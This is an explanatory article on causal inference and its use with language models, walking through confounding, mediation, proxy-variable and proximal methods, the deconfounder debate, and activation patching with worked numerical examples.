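# Causal inference and language models: mediators, proxy variables and hidden confounders

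## Confounders, mediators and proxies

Causal inference is the part of statistics that studies what would happen to one quantity if somebody changed another. It developed in fields like genetics, economics and epidemiology, where researchers often cannot run the experiment they want and have to work from records of what people did. More recently, researchers have applied the same methods to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some want to know which part of a model produces an answer, or whether the reasoning a model writes out influences its conclusion. Others want to know how the choice of model affects users' results, and correlations alone cannot answer any of these questions.

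In a textbook example, ice cream sales and violent crime rise together because both rise in hot weather, though neither causes the other. Temperature is a *confounder* here, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) uses the example to distinguish conditioning from intervening, which are easy to confuse. Conditioning on low sales means selecting the days when sales happened to be low, which will be cold days with less crime. Intervening means shutting the shops, which doesn't change the weather and therefore doesn't affect crime.

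Some notation helps distinguish the two. In a *causal graph*, each variable is a point and each possible direct influence is an arrow. The *do-operator* marks an intervention. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of the outcome Y if somebody set X to x in every case, which on the graph means erasing all arrows that point into X. *Potential outcomes* express the same idea case by case. Each patient has one potential outcome with the drug and one without it, but the record shows only one of them.

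*Identification* means showing that the data and the stated assumptions together determine a causal quantity uniquely. Under the formal definition in *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009), a quantity is identified if any two causal models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same data also agree on that quantity. The graph expresses the assumptions through its missing arrows, since leaving out an arrow rules out an influence, while drawing one only allows for it.

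### Adjusting for a confounder

Suppose two language models, A and B, handle 100 tasks each. Users have heard that A is good with difficult work, so they send it 80 hard tasks and 20 easy ones, while B gets 20 hard tasks and 80 easy ones.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Raw success | Adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18 of 20 (90%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 66% | 75% |
| Model B | 64 of 80 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 74% | 65% |

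A does better on both easy and hard tasks, yet its overall success rate is 8 points lower. Difficulty is the confounder because it influences both which model gets the task and whether the task succeeds.

*Back-door adjustment* compares outcomes within each level of difficulty and then averages over the levels. A's raw rate weights its two success rates by A's own mix of work: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%. The adjusted rate uses the mix across all 200 tasks, which is half and half:

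P(success | do(A)) = P(success | A, easy) × P(easy) + P(success | A, hard) × P(hard) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 75%

The same sum for B gives 65%, which puts A ahead by 10 points. We can use the records to predict what would happen if every task went to A because this intervention wouldn't change the share of hard tasks or A's success rate at each level of difficulty. It would only stop users from choosing a model based on the task.

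A back-door path in a causal graph connects the cause to the outcome but starts with an arrow pointing into the cause, which gives the path its name. For example, one such path runs from choice of model back to difficulty and then on to success. A set of variables is enough for adjustment if it blocks every back-door path and includes nothing that the cause influences.

Reversals of this kind are called Simpson's paradox. In Pearl, Glymour and Jewell's drug example, 93% of men recover with the drug and 87% without it, compared with 73% and 69% of women. The pooled table nevertheless makes the drug look harmful. Adjusting for gender gives recovery rates of 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without it, a benefit of about 5 points.

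The adjustment requires *overlap*, meaning that every kind of case must have some chance of receiving each treatment. A second way to calculate it shows why. This method divides A's successes at each difficulty by the probability that a task of that difficulty went to A. Its 18 easy successes become 18 / 0.2 = 90 and its 48 hard ones become 48 / 0.8 = 60, for a total of 150 out of 200, which is again 75%. If users had never given A an easy task, the first calculation would divide by zero, and if they had given it only one, the estimate for easy tasks would depend entirely on that task. Matching and regression are other ways to estimate the same quantity, and as *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) points out, the graph adds a rule for choosing the variables to these familiar techniques.

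The 10-point lead is correct only if difficulty is the sole confounder. Users who prefer A may also write clearer instructions, and the log does not record clarity. Pearl states that statistical methods alone can neither detect nor correct confounding, and that a bigger sample does not make causal assumptions matter any less. Some methods can partly get around a hidden confounder, such as front-door adjustment, which uses a mediator, and proximal causal inference, which uses two proxies, but each rests on its own assumptions.

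### Adjusting for a mediator

Suppose the log also records whether the model ran its code before answering. A does this more often than B, and it raises the success rate, so this column is correlated with both the model and success. Any variable on the path from cause to outcome can show the same pattern, so correlations alone can't establish that the column is another confounder, though an analyst might take it for one.

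But the choice of model influences whether the code gets run, rather than the reverse. The column recording whether it was run is therefore a *mediator*, a variable through which some or all of a cause's effect on the outcome passes. Comparing A and B only among tasks with the same entry in that column removes whatever A gains by checking its work, which is part of what makes A the better model. If A's entire lead came from running code, and nothing else disturbed the comparison, the adjusted lead would be zero. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell make the same contrast in medicine. They adjust for gender because it influences who takes the drug, but not for blood pressure at the end of the study, because the drug influences it.

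*Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that adjusting for a mediator can make a total effect look larger as well as smaller. In its simulated data, education lowers smoking, smoking raises the risk of breast cancer, and education raises the risk through all other routes combined. The correct total effect was an increase in risk of 2 percentage points, but adjusting for smoking raised the estimate to 13 because it blocked the one path through which education lowered the risk. When the path through the mediator is stronger than the other routes combined, the same mistake reverses the sign of the estimated effect.

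Selecting cases by their mediator creates a second hazard. Suppose clear instructions make any model more likely both to run its code and to succeed. B seldom runs code on its own, so the tasks on which it did tend to have clear instructions, and B looks better in that subset than it should. Forcing both models to run their code on every task would avoid this selection. Pearl therefore insists that "holding the mediator fixed" must mean physically setting it, not sorting the data by its value.

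### Total, direct and indirect effects

Sometimes a researcher wants to measure the path through the mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) describes a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The *total effect* is the difference between giving the drug and withholding it when patients are free to take aspirin as they choose.

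The *direct effect* is the effect of giving the drug while keeping each patient's aspirin at the level they would have taken without it. Fixing aspirin at the same dose for everybody instead defines a "controlled" direct effect, which may depend on the dose. The *indirect effect* is harder to isolate, because holding a variable constant does not stop the drug from acting directly. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient the aspirin they would have taken with the drug.

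When the parts of a system work on each other, this is no longer the only sensible definition. Take a case with four possible outcomes:

| | Mediator at baseline | Mediator changed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else at baseline | 0 | 1 |
| Everything else changed | 2 | 6 |

The total effect is 6 − 0 = 6, and the direct effect, with the mediator left at baseline, is 2 − 0 = 2. For the indirect effect there are two candidates:

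- The *pure indirect effect* is the change when only the mediator moves to its treated value and everything else stays at baseline: 1 − 0 = 1.
- The *total indirect effect* is what the outcome loses when only the mediator goes back to baseline and everything else stays treated: 6 − 2 = 4.

The mediator therefore accounts for a sixth of the effect if the rest of the system is held in its original state (the pure indirect effect), or two thirds if the rest of the system has changed (the total indirect effect). The direct effect and the total indirect effect add up to the total effect, 2 + 4 = 6. With the pure indirect effect instead, the sum is only 2 + 1 = 3. The missing 3 is the interaction, which appears only when the mediator and the rest of the system change together. Linear systems have no such interaction, so the two indirect effects are equal.

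*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives an extreme example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack the disease together. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so the direct effect and the pure indirect effect are both zero, even though the treatment works. Using the total indirect effect would attribute the treatment's entire effect to the protein.

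Both versions are called the "natural indirect effect". In 1992 the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland used the terms "pure" and "total" effects. Pearl introduced "natural", and his formula keeps the treatment at baseline, which gives 1 in the example. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses the same name with the treatment on, which gives 4, and notes that with the other version the direct and indirect effects do not simply add up to the total effect. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) even attributes the version that gives 4 to Pearl. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* uses both versions and calls them the "pure natural" and "total natural" indirect effects.

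The same confusion appears in research on language models. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, measure the pure version by changing a component inside the model while holding the prompt fixed. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the name to the total version and explain in a footnote that Pearl's usage differs. The general formula in Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, compares a normal run with a run on the same prompt in which one component takes another value. With the numbers above, the change is 1 on the baseline prompt and 4 on the altered prompt, so anyone comparing two such studies has to check which prompt each one used.

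### Three roles for a language model

In a study of patients, two of the four outcomes in the table normally cannot be observed, even if the drug is assigned at random. One is the outcome for an untreated patient who takes as much aspirin as they would have taken if treated. Researchers could learn that amount only by treating the patient.

The difficulty disappears for researchers with access to a language model's internals, because they can run the same model on the same sentence as often as they like. Vig and colleagues start from the prompt "The nurse said that" and record how likely the model is to continue with "he" (3.1%) or "she" (22.4%), a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to about 13.1. Researchers can observe both outcomes, as well as the outcomes of runs in which a single internal component takes the value it had under the other prompt. Mueller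 and colleagues treat the network's chain of computations as the complete causal graph, with every component a possible mediator. Researchers can set these components at will, and the open questions are mostly about which ones to set, to what values, and how to interpret the results.

Very often, though, researchers have only records of a model's use or training. A company may have logs of who used which model for what, or a laboratory may know what went into a training run that nobody will repeat. The example of models A and B is one of these cases. The logs don't include how B would have handled the tasks that users sent to A, so confounding and overlap are as much of a concern as ever, however transparent the model's internals may be.

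Researchers can also use a language model to measure variables in a study of something else. Medical notes may mention that a patient smokes even when the database has no field for smoking, and a model can read the notes and fill in that information. The result is a *proxy variable*, a measured variable that carries imperfect information about one that was not measured. The proxy's accuracy can change the result of the study. Suppose nobody had recorded task difficulty in the comparison of A and B, and a language model labelled each task as easy or hard with 80% accuracy, with errors unrelated to which model got the task or whether it succeeded. Adjusting for those labels would reduce B's false lead from 8 points to about 3. At 90% accuracy, A would come out ahead by less than 2 points, when the true gap is 10.

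## What theory allows when a confounder is hidden

If nobody recorded how hard the 200 tasks were, the log shows only that model A succeeded on 66 of its 100 tasks and model B on 74 of its 100. These figures fit the earlier story, in which A got the harder work and is 10 points better, but they fit equally well if both models got the same mix of tasks and B is 8 points better. The effect is therefore not identified, and a longer log that still omitted difficulty wouldn't help.

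The log limits the possible answers. The 100 tasks that went to B might all have failed or all have succeeded if they had gone to A instead, so A's success rate across all the tasks could be anywhere from 33% to 83%. By the same reasoning, B's could be anywhere from 37% to 87%. A's lead is therefore between −54 and +46 points, so either model could be better. To narrow this range, researchers need another recorded variable and an assumption about how it relates to the hidden one.

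### A label with a known error rate

Take again the language model that labels tasks as easy or hard with 80% accuracy, and suppose it is equally accurate on both kinds. Of A's tasks, it labels 32 as easy: 16 of the 20 that really are easy, plus 16 of the 80 hard ones. The full log looks like this on average, which is why B's successes are not whole numbers:

| | Labelled easy | Labelled hard | Adjusted for the label |
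|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 24 of 32 (75%) | 42 of 68 (62%) | 68.4% |
| Model B | 53.2 of 68 (78%) | 20.8 of 32 (65%) | 71.6% |

Adjusting for the label reduces B's false lead only to about 3 points because, as the table shows, A's tasks are still harder than B's within each label. Half of the tasks labelled easy that went to A are really hard, compared with 4 of the 68 that went to B.

Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, report that adjusting for an imperfect label of a hidden confounder generally moves the estimate in the right direction if the confounder has two levels and the label's errors are unrelated to the treatment or the outcome. With more than two levels, this requires extra assumptions, such as that the outcome consistently rises or falls with the confounder, and even then some bias remains.

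An analyst who knows the error rate can do much better. Let E be the number of A's successes on tasks that were truly easy and H the number on tasks that were truly hard. The label mixes them in known proportions:

0.8 × E + 0.2 × H = 24

0.2 × E + 0.8 × H = 42

The only solution is E = 18 and H = 48, the true counts. Using the observed task counts, 32 and 68, in the same equations gives 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones. The same method recovers B's figures, and ordinary back-door adjustment then gives the correct lead of 10 points.

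For a confounder with more than two levels, the error rates form a matrix, and the analyst multiplies the observed counts by its inverse. The epidemiologists Greenland and Lash described this matrix adjustment, and Pearl (2010) and Kuroki and Pearl (2014) used it to identify causal effects. *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald, 2026) restates and proves this result. The matrix must be invertible, which excludes a label that is right half the time, because the two equations above would then have the same left-hand side. Among tasks of the same true difficulty, the label must also be independent of both the model and the outcome. A labeller that sees only the task description may meet this condition, but one that reads the whole transcript may mark a task as hard because the model failed at it, and the equations would no longer hold. Proxies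 that language models predict from text (covered in a later section) often have this problem.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed error rate. If the analyst believes the label is 85% accurate when it is really 80%, the corrected lead is 3.5 points instead of 10, and nothing in the log looks wrong. Assuming 75% produces a visible contradiction, because A would have 15 successes on 14 easy tasks. The correction also magnifies chance fluctuations. At 80% accuracy, one extra task labeled "easy" by chance raises the estimated number of easy tasks by 1.7, and at 55% accuracy by 10.

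### A single proxy for a continuous confounder

Many confounders are continuous. Vollmer and colleagues give the example of cancer patients' overall fitness, which affects both the treatment they get and how long they live. Doctors record it only as a rough performance score. Adjusting for such a score leaves some bias, as adjusting for the task labels did. In one of their simulated designs, each unit of treatment raises the outcome by 1. Ignoring the confounder gives an estimate of 1.5, and adjusting for the noisy proxy only reduces this to 1.33.

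Kuroki and Pearl solved the continuous case for linear systems with normally distributed noise. Vollmer and colleagues extend the result to any treatment and outcome, as long as the proxy has the form W = b(U) + noise, where U is the hidden confounder. The noise must be independent of U and have a known distribution. The function b must give different values for different values of U. A proxy that depended on the square of U would fail, because 2 and −2 have the same square. The proxy also needs at least as many dimensions as the confounder.

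The remaining condition is that the Fourier transform of the noise distribution is never zero. Adding independent noise blurs the distribution of b(U). That distribution can be broken down into waves of different frequencies, and the noise multiplies each wave by a factor that depends only on the noise distribution. An analyst who knows these factors can divide them out, except where a factor is zero and the wave is lost. Normal, Laplace, Cauchy and gamma noise all meet this condition.

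Their estimator, SPICE-Net, trains a neural network to generate the proxy from the treatment and outcome, with the known noise added near the end. Leaving out the noise gives simulated values of b(U), which the analyst can adjust for in the usual way. With 2,000 simulated records, SPICE-Net had the lowest error on all four designs among methods that did not see the true confounder. Vollmer and colleagues also ran it on data from a light tunnel, a physical device with lamps and sensors whose causal links are known. When the proxy was nearly noise-free, adjusting for the proxy itself worked about as well as SPICE-Net. With more noise, SPICE-Net stayed close to what adjusting for the true confounder would give, while adjusting for the proxy did not.

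To learn how noisy the proxy was, they made a separate run of the tunnel with the confounder set to zero. This is seldom possible outside a laboratory, but sometimes the noise distribution is already known. The US Census Bureau, for instance, adds random noise from a known distribution to its data to protect people's privacy. A variant of SPICE-Net estimates the size of the noise from the main data instead. It gave reasonable results in the simulations, but no theorem guarantees that it works.

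### Going through a mediator

*Front-door adjustment* needs no measurement of the confounder at all. Pearl introduced it in the 1990s, and it relies on a mediator that carries the whole effect. Suppose the log contains no difficulty labels but does record whether the model ran its code before answering. A runs its code on 75% of tasks and B on 25%, however hard the task is, and A has no other advantage. The recorded success rates are:

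| | Code run | Code not run |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 71% | 51% |
| Model B | 89% | 69% |

These rates are consistent with the original example and arise if running the code raises success from 75% to 95% on easy tasks and from 45% to 65% on hard ones. The analyst gets the right answer in two steps without seeing either set of figures.

**From the model to the mediator.** Nothing influences both the choice of model and whether the code gets run, so the recorded frequencies are already causal. Sending every task to A would mean that code ran on 75% of them. With X for the model and M for the mediator:

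P(M = m | do(X = x)) = P(M = m | X = x)

**From the mediator to the outcome.** Running the code and succeeding do share a back-door path, which goes from running the code back to the model, from there to difficulty, and on to success. The choice of model lies on this path and the log records it, so adjusting for the model blocks the path. Each model handled half of the tasks:

P(success | do(run)) = 0.5 × 71% + 0.5 × 89% = 80%

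P(success | do(not run)) = 0.5 × 51% + 0.5 × 69% = 60%

Since the model matters only through running the code, the two steps combine. Sending everything to A gives 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% = 75%, and sending everything to B gives 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 60% = 65%. The lead is 10 points, as it should be. In general:

P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) × Σₓ′ P(y | x′, m) × P(x′)

The inner sum runs over both models for every value of x, so the estimate for A depends partly on B's tasks. This is how the formula corrects for A's harder workload.

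It requires three conditions:

- **The mediator carries the whole effect.** If A also wrote better answers, worth 5 points whether or not it ran its code, its true lead would be 15 points. The formula would still give 10, because it measures only what passes through the mediator.
- **No hidden variable influences both the cause and the mediator.** Suppose users who like A also tend to turn on a setting that makes any model run its code. Part of the gap between 75% and 25% then comes from the setting, and the analyst would wrongly count it as an effect of A. The step from mediator to outcome suffers as well, because among the tasks that went to A the setting becomes correlated with difficulty.
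- **Adjusting for the cause blocks every back-door path from the mediator to the outcome.** If clear instructions make a model more likely both to run its code and to succeed, comparing tasks within one model no longer isolates the effect of running the code. The same happens if the models run their code more often when the task is hard.

There must also be overlap, because if a model always runs its code, the second column has no tasks. The conditions about hidden variables cannot be checked from the log. The requirement that a single recorded step carries the whole effect is hard for most systems to meet, including language models. A later section examines prompting methods that several researchers have built for language models using this formula.

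### Two proxies with unknown error rates

*Proximal causal inference* goes back to imperfect measurements of the confounder, but uses two of them and doesn't need to know how accurate either one is. Suppose the 200 tasks came from two teams, and each team sent 50 tasks to each model. Team 1 has easier work on the whole. The log includes the label with its 80% accuracy, but this time the analyst doesn't know that figure:

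| | Labelled easy | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, team 1 | 38% | 69% |
| Model A, team 2 | 26% | 63% |
| Model B, team 1 | 74% | 77% |
| Model B, team 2 | 62% | 71% |

Among A's tasks, the share labelled "easy" is 12 percentage points higher in team 1 than in team 2, and the success rate is 6 points higher. Both differences come from the same hidden difference in difficulty, so each extra point of "easy" labels corresponds to half a point of success. Across all 200 tasks, 50% are labelled "easy". If A had received a representative mix, its share of "easy" labels would have risen from team 1's 38% to 50%, and its success rate from 69% to 75%. The same calculation for B starts at 77% and subtracts half of 24 points, which gives 65%, 10 points below A.

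The calculation works because each proxy satisfies its own independence condition. In the usual notation, Z is the treatment-side proxy and W is the outcome-side proxy. Here the treatment is the team and the outcome is the label.

- Among tasks with the same model and the same difficulty, Z is independent of the outcome. Teams may prefer different models, but they must not affect success in any other way.
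- Among tasks of the same difficulty, W is independent of both the model and Z. The label may be wrong, but not more often for one model or one team.

*Proximal Causal Learning under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) states these conditions and two more. The hidden variable and the measured covariates must together account for all the confounding, and there must be overlap at each level of the hidden variable.

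Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues (2020), in *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning*, give examples from HIV research. Doctors use a patient's CD4 cell count to decide when to start treatment. The count is an imprecise measure of the state of the immune system, which drives the disease, so it could serve as Z. In a study of cognitive decline, a score on a short test of memory and thinking could serve as W. Analysts usually adjust for all such variables and hope that together they capture the confounder. In proximal inference, analysts instead sort their variables into common causes, treatment-side proxies and outcome-side proxies.

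#### The bridge function

The half-point rule is a special case of a more general device. A *bridge function* h(w, x) assigns a number to each value of W under each treatment, chosen so that its average matches the observed outcomes for every value of Z:

P(success | z, x) = Σ_w h(w, x) × P(w | z, x)

For model A this gives two equations, one for each team:

0.38 × h(easy, A) + 0.62 × h(hard, A) = 0.69

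0.26 × h(easy, A) + 0.74 × h(hard, A) = 0.63

The solution is h(easy, A) = 1.0 and h(hard, A) = 0.5. For B the values are 0.9 and 0.4. These are not success rates, since A succeeds on only 75% of the tasks labelled easy, and in other examples they can exceed 1. What matters is that they give the right answer at each level of the hidden variable. Truly easy tasks have the label "easy" 80% of the time, and 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%, which is A's success rate on easy tasks. For hard tasks the sum is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, also correct. The analyst can't do these last two sums, but the theory guarantees their result. It follows that averaging h over the labels of all tasks gives the causal quantity:

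P(success | do(x)) = Σ_w h(w, x) × P(w)

For A that is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%.

The guarantee depends on a condition called *completeness*. In the example, the bridge function may make an error r(easy) for truly easy tasks and r(hard) for truly hard ones. Of the tasks that A received, 30% of team 1's and 10% of team 2's are truly easy, so matching both teams' outcomes requires 0.3 × r(easy) + 0.7 × r(hard) = 0 and 0.1 × r(easy) + 0.9 × r(hard) = 0. Both equations hold only if both errors are zero. In general, completeness requires Z to vary enough with the hidden variable that only a zero error averages to zero at every value of Z. If some tasks were very hard, there would be three errors but still only two equations, so nonzero errors could cancel. When the variables are categorical, each proxy therefore needs at least as many values as the confounder. For continuous variables, the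 sum becomes an integral equation, which may have several solutions, but Miao and colleagues prove that they all give the same causal effect.

Kuroki and Pearl had also used two proxies. Their method first recovers the error rates, and outside normally distributed systems this works only if W has no influence on the outcome. Miao and colleagues showed that the error rates cancel out of the final formula, so an analyst can skip that step and allow W to affect the outcome directly. They also showed that when proxies have too few values to estimate the size of the treatment's effect, an analyst can sometimes still use them to test whether there is one.

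#### What the data can check

The analyst can check whether the proxies are related to each other because, as Miao and colleagues point out, this part of their condition uses only recorded variables. In the table, the share of "easy" labels differs between the teams for both models. If it did not, the half-point rule would require dividing by zero.

The data cannot test the independence conditions, because these compare tasks of equal difficulty and nobody recorded difficulty. If team 1 also wrote clearer prompts, its higher success would look the same in the data as a further difference in difficulty. For the same reason, the data cannot show how many levels the hidden variable has, or whether both models had a chance of being used at every level. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are no more testable than the usual assumption that all confounders were measured,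 but argue that the conditions are easier to judge from knowledge of the subject.

In studies of air pollution and hospital admissions, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues suggest using pollution after the admission as Z and admissions before the pollution as W, because later events can't cause earlier ones. This rules out direct effects between those variables, but not every other connection.

Even with valid proxies, the estimates can be very unstable. With 50 tasks in each row of the table, the 6-point difference in success between A's two teams has a standard error of more than 9 points, so the analyst couldn't be sure of its sign, let alone divide it by 12 and extrapolate. Integral equations make this worse because small errors in the estimated outcomes can cause large errors in the bridge function. To limit these errors, analysts usually restrict the bridge function to a simple form, such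 as a straight line, which adds an assumption. *Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies* (2026) addresses the problem for effects on the whole distribution of outcomes rather than only the average.

### Transfer to a new domain

Suppose a third team is about to start using the models, and the analyst has only the labels for its tasks, 70% of which are "easy". The bridge function from the first two teams predicts that A will succeed on 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85% of the new team's tasks and B on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75%.

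Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues (2025) prove in *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* that this works in general for a hidden confounder with a limited number of levels. Their domains correspond to the teams. The mix of the hidden variable's levels may differ between domains, but the error rates of the proxy and the effect of the treatment at each level must stay the same. The known domains must also differ enough from one another, which is again a condition on the rank of a matrix. In simulations, the estimation errors grew as this matrix got closer to being non-invertible. Analysts can use the data to estimate how close it is, and treat the results with caution if it is too close.

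They tested the method on hotel searches from the travel site Expedia, to estimate how being listed first affects the chance of a click. Each hotel was a domain, and the price band served as a proxy for hidden qualities such as location. Expedia had shown some users the hotels in random order, so the true effect could be estimated separately. Across 18 target hotels, the method's estimates of the click probability were off by 0.044 on average. The error was 0.051 when data from the other hotels were pooled without adjustment, and 0.053 when they were adjusted for price. Using the target hotel's own clicks without adjustment was worse, at 0.080, although its confidence intervals also overlapped with those from the randomised searches for every hotel. The method improved on unadjusted pooling by less than one percentage point, which is weak evidence that the correction works on real data.

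### Inferring the confounder from many causes

Another idea is to reconstruct the hidden variable from patterns in the data. Sood and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, describe records in which higher insulin doses go with higher blood sugar because the hidden variable, type of diabetes, influences both. If the patients fall into two recognisable clusters, an analyst can compare doses within each cluster to find that insulin lowers blood sugar.

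In *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, first released in 2018, the statisticians Yixin Wang and David Blei proposed a general method of this kind, the *deconfounder*. It applies when a study has many causes at once, such as hundreds of genes that may affect a disease. A hidden variable that influences several of the genes makes them correlated. The analyst therefore fits a *factor model*, which uses a few unobserved variables to explain the correlations among many observed ones, and adjusts for the inferred variables as a "substitute confounder". A confounder that affects only one cause doesn't create such correlations, so the method assumes that the analyst has measured every confounder of that type.

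*On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (D'Amour, 2019) showed that correlations among the causes are not enough to identify their effects. Its first counterexample is a linear system in which data on the causes determine the pattern of the hidden variable's influence but not its scale. Different scales fit the data equally well but imply different effects on the outcome. In a numerical case, the possible effects ranged from the wrong sign to nearly twice the true size. Adding more causes need not shrink this range.

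Knowing the factor model exactly doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 30% of all people have a hidden trait. Among people with a particular combination of genes, half have the trait and half, not necessarily the same people, fall ill. If the illness occurs only in people with the trait, giving everybody this combination would make 30% of them ill. If it occurs only in people without the trait, the figure would be 70%. The observed genes and illness rate are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which figure is right.

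With enough causes, the analyst might be able to work out from the genes who has the trait. But then the people with any given combination of genes either all have the trait or all lack it, so overlap fails completely. D'Amour's theorem covers both situations by showing that, without assumptions about the mathematical form of the outcome, the effect is either not identified or equal to the unadjusted comparison. Imai and Jiang (2019), in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, raise the same problem with overlap, though they welcome the method as opening a new line of research.

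Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019), in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, objected that confounding is a relationship between the causes and the potential outcomes, and a model of the causes alone contains no potential outcomes. They also warned about causes that influence each other, as when doctors prescribe one medicine to treat the side effects of another. To make the two medicines independent, the substitute confounder would have to capture whatever links them, which may be a mediator of the first medicine's effect.

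Wang and Blei (2019), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes: A Reply to Ogburn et al.*, denied that their original paper had foundational errors. Their theorems require the causes to determine the substitute confounder exactly, and they said this requirement keeps mediators and other variables tied to a single cause out of it. They advised against using the method when causes influence each other.

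*Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) illustrates the dispute with a small example. Each patient has an even chance of getting each of two drugs, independently. The patients who would recover under some fixed treatment plan are exactly those who got one drug but not the other. Neither drug on its own is correlated with whether a patient would recover under that plan. Because the drugs are independent given the result of an unrelated coin toss, the coin toss qualifies as a substitute confounder. But knowing which of the two drugs a patient got perfectly predicts whether they would recover under the plan, so the confounding is total, and adjusting for the coin toss does not reduce it.

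Wang and Blei (2020), in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, answered that the coin toss does not meet their conditions because the causes do not determine it. They also restated the assumption about single-cause confounders in a stricter form suggested by Imai and Jiang, and conceded in a footnote that one of the counterexamples satisfies their original version. They said the method is not a turnkey solution and agreed that its assumptions cannot be checked.

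Ogburn and colleagues accepted in an update that the stricter assumptions are enough for the substitute to control for confounding, but said the original theorems then fail. Those theorems use the average outcome for a given set of causes and value of the substitute. If the causes determine the substitute, most such combinations are impossible. Ogburn and colleagues compare this to asking for the average outcome when A = 1 and A² = 10. Wang and Blei had acknowledged this lack of overlap and said further technical assumptions deal with it.

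The two sides disagree less about what those further assumptions can achieve. Ogburn and colleagues regard one of the theorems as largely correct, because it assumes that the confounder only sorts people into clusters and that the causes have the same effect in every cluster. They also agree that factor models can work in genetics, where shared ancestry affects both the genes and the disease. The adjustment works there because of what researchers know about ancestry, and independence among the causes is a by-product.

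D'Amour simulated estimation without such knowledge. He estimated an effect from 15,000 records and added a weak penalty to the fitting procedure, of a kind analysts often choose for convenience. Changing the penalty could move the estimate anywhere in the range consistent with the data. When he added two proxies of the hidden confounder, the penalty made almost no difference, though the estimates still varied considerably between simulated datasets.

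## Patching experiments inside the model

A language model splits its prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Both add their output to the running list:

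new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

The numbers computed along the way are *activations*, and the last token's final state determines the probabilities of the next word.

These computations make up the network's complete causal graph. The program specifies every arrow, whereas researchers studying patients have to argue about which ones to leave out. The same prompt and weights give the same activations every time, so no unrecorded variable can affect them.

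Confounding can still mislead a researcher who only observes the model. Suppose a neuron tends to be active just before the model writes "she". The prompt influences both the neuron and the answer, so the neuron may be responding to the word "nurse" while nothing later in the network uses its value. Vig and colleagues point out this weakness in probing classifiers, which are small models trained to predict a property, such as gender, from activations. A classifier can predict the property even if the language model does not use that information.

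Researchers remove the confounding by keeping the prompt fixed and overwriting the neuron's value. This is a literal use of the do-operator, because the neuron's value no longer depends on anything before it. Everything that doesn't depend on the neuron stays the same, so any change in the answer must come through the neuron. That conclusion applies only to the prompts tested. If two prompts differ in several ways, patching the neuron's value from one into the other may transfer several of those differences at once.

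### A patch step by step

*Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run of a model with its value from a run on another prompt. With Vig and colleagues' example, it goes as follows:

1. **The clean run.** The model reads "The nurse said that". As before, the ratio of "he" to "she" is about 0.14.
2. **The counterfactual run.** The model reads "The man said that", which gives the ratio of about 13.1, and the researcher saves the activations.
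3. **The patched run.** The model reads "The nurse said that" again. When the computation reaches the chosen neuron at the word "nurse", the researcher overwrites its value with the one saved at the word "man". The later layers then run as usual.
4. **The score.** The researcher compares the patched run with the clean one.

Vig and colleagues measure each effect as the relative change in the ratio. The total effect of changing the word itself is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. If patching one neuron raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, that neuron's indirect effect would be 0.21 / 0.14 − 1 = 0.5.

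Mueller and colleagues also list zero and the component's average over many inputs as possible replacement values. These test what happens when the component's information is missing, while a value from a second prompt, such as "The man said that", tests what happens when the information is different.

### Noising and denoising

Researchers usually call the prompt that produces the behaviour they are studying "clean" and the other one "corrupted". *Noising* means patching a corrupted activation into the clean run to see how much of the behaviour disappears. *Denoising* means patching a clean activation into the corrupted run to see how much of it comes back.

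The two experiments use the same prompts and the same component, but the rest of the model is in a different state in each. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, with the clean prompt as the treatment, denoising measures the pure indirect effect and noising measures the total indirect effect. In the earlier table of four outcomes, with the corrupted run as the baseline, denoising the mediator gives an effect of 1 and noising it gives an effect of 4.

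The labels can be confusing. Vig and colleagues measure the pure indirect effect by patching the run on "nurse". Someone who calls that prompt clean would describe the same run as noising.

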